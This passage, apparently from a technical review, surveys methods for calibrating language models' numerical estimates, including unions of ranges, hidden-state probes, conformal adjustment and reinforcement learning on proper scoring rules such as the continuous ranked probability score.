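A union can be much wider than the ranges it combines. The ranges 10^4 to 10^5, 10^4.5 to 10^5.5 and 10^6 to 10^7 are each one order of magnitude wide, but their union spans three. If the model writes 3.4 instead of 3.4 million in one of its answers, the union spans at least six orders. Each extra order of magnitude in width improves the 90% interval score only if it reduces the average miss by more than 0.05 orders. Bahaj and colleagues' main results don't include the widths, so we can't tell whether the unions improved the score.

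A union also has no confidence level of its own. On MMLU, the union of three 60% ranges covered 77% of the answers and the union of three 95% ranges covered 76%, so the first was too wide and the second too narrow. Adding ranges raises coverage, but a user without known answers can't tell when to stop. A user who has them could apply conformal adjustment to the unions.

### Reading the spread from inside the model

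*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, from March 2026, describes probes, small programs that use a model's hidden states to predict the whole spread of its numerical answers before it has written a digit. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B about 66,000 sequences of numbers to continue and recorded 100 answers to each. The probe's input is the hidden states in the last eight layers at the end of the sequence. For each of seven quantiles from 2.5% to 97.5%, one part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts the value at that scale.

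A companion probe for single numbers got the exponent right more than 90% of the time. The 90% ranges from the quantile probe contained about 91% of the model's own answers on invented sequences. Coverage fell to 88.5% on real data such as birth and air passenger figures, 82.1% on real datasets left out of the probe's training, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on invented sequences. So a probe needs training data much like the questions it will be used on. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a new probe for every model.

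These percentages are shares of the model's own answers, not of the true values. The probe avoids repeated sampling, but it can't detect an error that recurs in every answer.

Predicting the error is a different task that requires examples with known answers. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, did this for longer outputs such as summaries, translations and computer code. They measured how much a language model's answers to the same request agreed and how confident it said it was. They then fitted ordinary statistical models to predict an output's quality score, with a 95% range, from these measurements. As few as 16 scored examples were enough for useful predictions.

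For numerical estimates, the same approach would predict the size of the log error from the spread of the answers, the width of the stated range and perhaps the subject. Conformal adjustment is a simpler version that calculates a single number from past errors and applies it to every question.

### Training on a proper score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward usually depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule for the model's stated confidence, and the same idea can apply to numerical answers.

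Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained a model on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for a whole distribution. Their model gives twelve single numbers for each question, and the group earns

reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between answers)

The average in the second term runs over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Each answer then gets credit equal to the amount the group's reward would fall without it. In the paper's example, the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Together the three answers get a reward of −0.89. Without the 8 the reward would be −1.25, so the 8 gets a credit of 0.36, the same as the 4, while the 3 gets only 0.11. A reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last, but here it gets credit because it is the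 only answer above the truth.

Park and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict the running time or memory use of computer code and three properties of molecules. They used the spread of the model's repeated answers as its uncertainty. With their training, the coverage of the 90% ranges was off by 3 percentage points on average over the five datasets, compared with 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers and 42 after training on squared error. Training on squared error had taught the model to give nearly the same answer every time. On memory use, its answers to the same question typically differed by 0.002 bytes, although they were wrong by about 30,000 bytes on average.

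Park and colleagues computed the three coverage figures after a further correction, which rescaled the widths for every method. Without it, even the model trained on the proper score would have given ranges that were much too narrow, because its typical error on the three chemistry datasets was three to eight times the spread of its answers. The spread of an untrained model's answers doesn't indicate where its errors are larger. Training seems to have improved this, so that the answers varied more on questions where the model was further off, which explains why a simple rescaling then worked so well.

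The one exception was running times, where the trained model's answers were more accurate but so tightly bunched that a few difficult cases gave it a worse overall score than ordinary fine-tuning (0.339 against 0.307). With the worst 2% of cases left out, the trained model scored better.

Others have used similar scores. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the part of the model that produces words with one that produces quantiles, and trains it with the same lopsided penalties that make up the interval score. Park and colleagues tried quantile outputs on top of a frozen model and got less accurate predictions than with their own method. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains gpt-oss-20b to spread its probability over eight ordered bins for how much a change would speed up a program, using a reward that drops less for being one bin off than for being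 several off. The same reward would suit a Fermi problem with one bin for each power of ten.

### Training compared with prompting

Stating the 90% level in the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's shortfall in coverage from 22 points to 15, or by about a third. Training in the study by Park and colleagues reduced the shortfall from 15 points to 3, or by four fifths, but it started from a model already fine-tuned on the task rather than from a plain prompt. The training also needed thousands of labelled examples for some of the tasks, and each run took one to two days on four high-end chips. The resulting model predicts only one kind of quantity. It is unknown whether the better spread would carry over to a question about restaurants or silver, and nobody seems to have published results for a model trained on the interval score of its stated ranges.

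Evidence from yes-or-no forecasts is mixed on whether training a model on proper scores improves its calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained five versions of a model, each on a different proper score. All five were better calibrated than the original on 965 new questions. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that training on such a score should produce calibrated forecasts in principle but makes calibration worse in practice.

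Known answers can be used to train the model or to correct its ranges afterwards, and the choice depends partly on which makes better use of them. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, therefore call for tests that compare training on a proper score with correction afterwards, using the same model, data and computing budget. For numerical ranges, the obvious alternative to training is conformal adjustment, which needs only a few dozen known answers and no access to the model. It can correct the average width of the ranges, but only training offers a way to teach the model which questions need wider ones.
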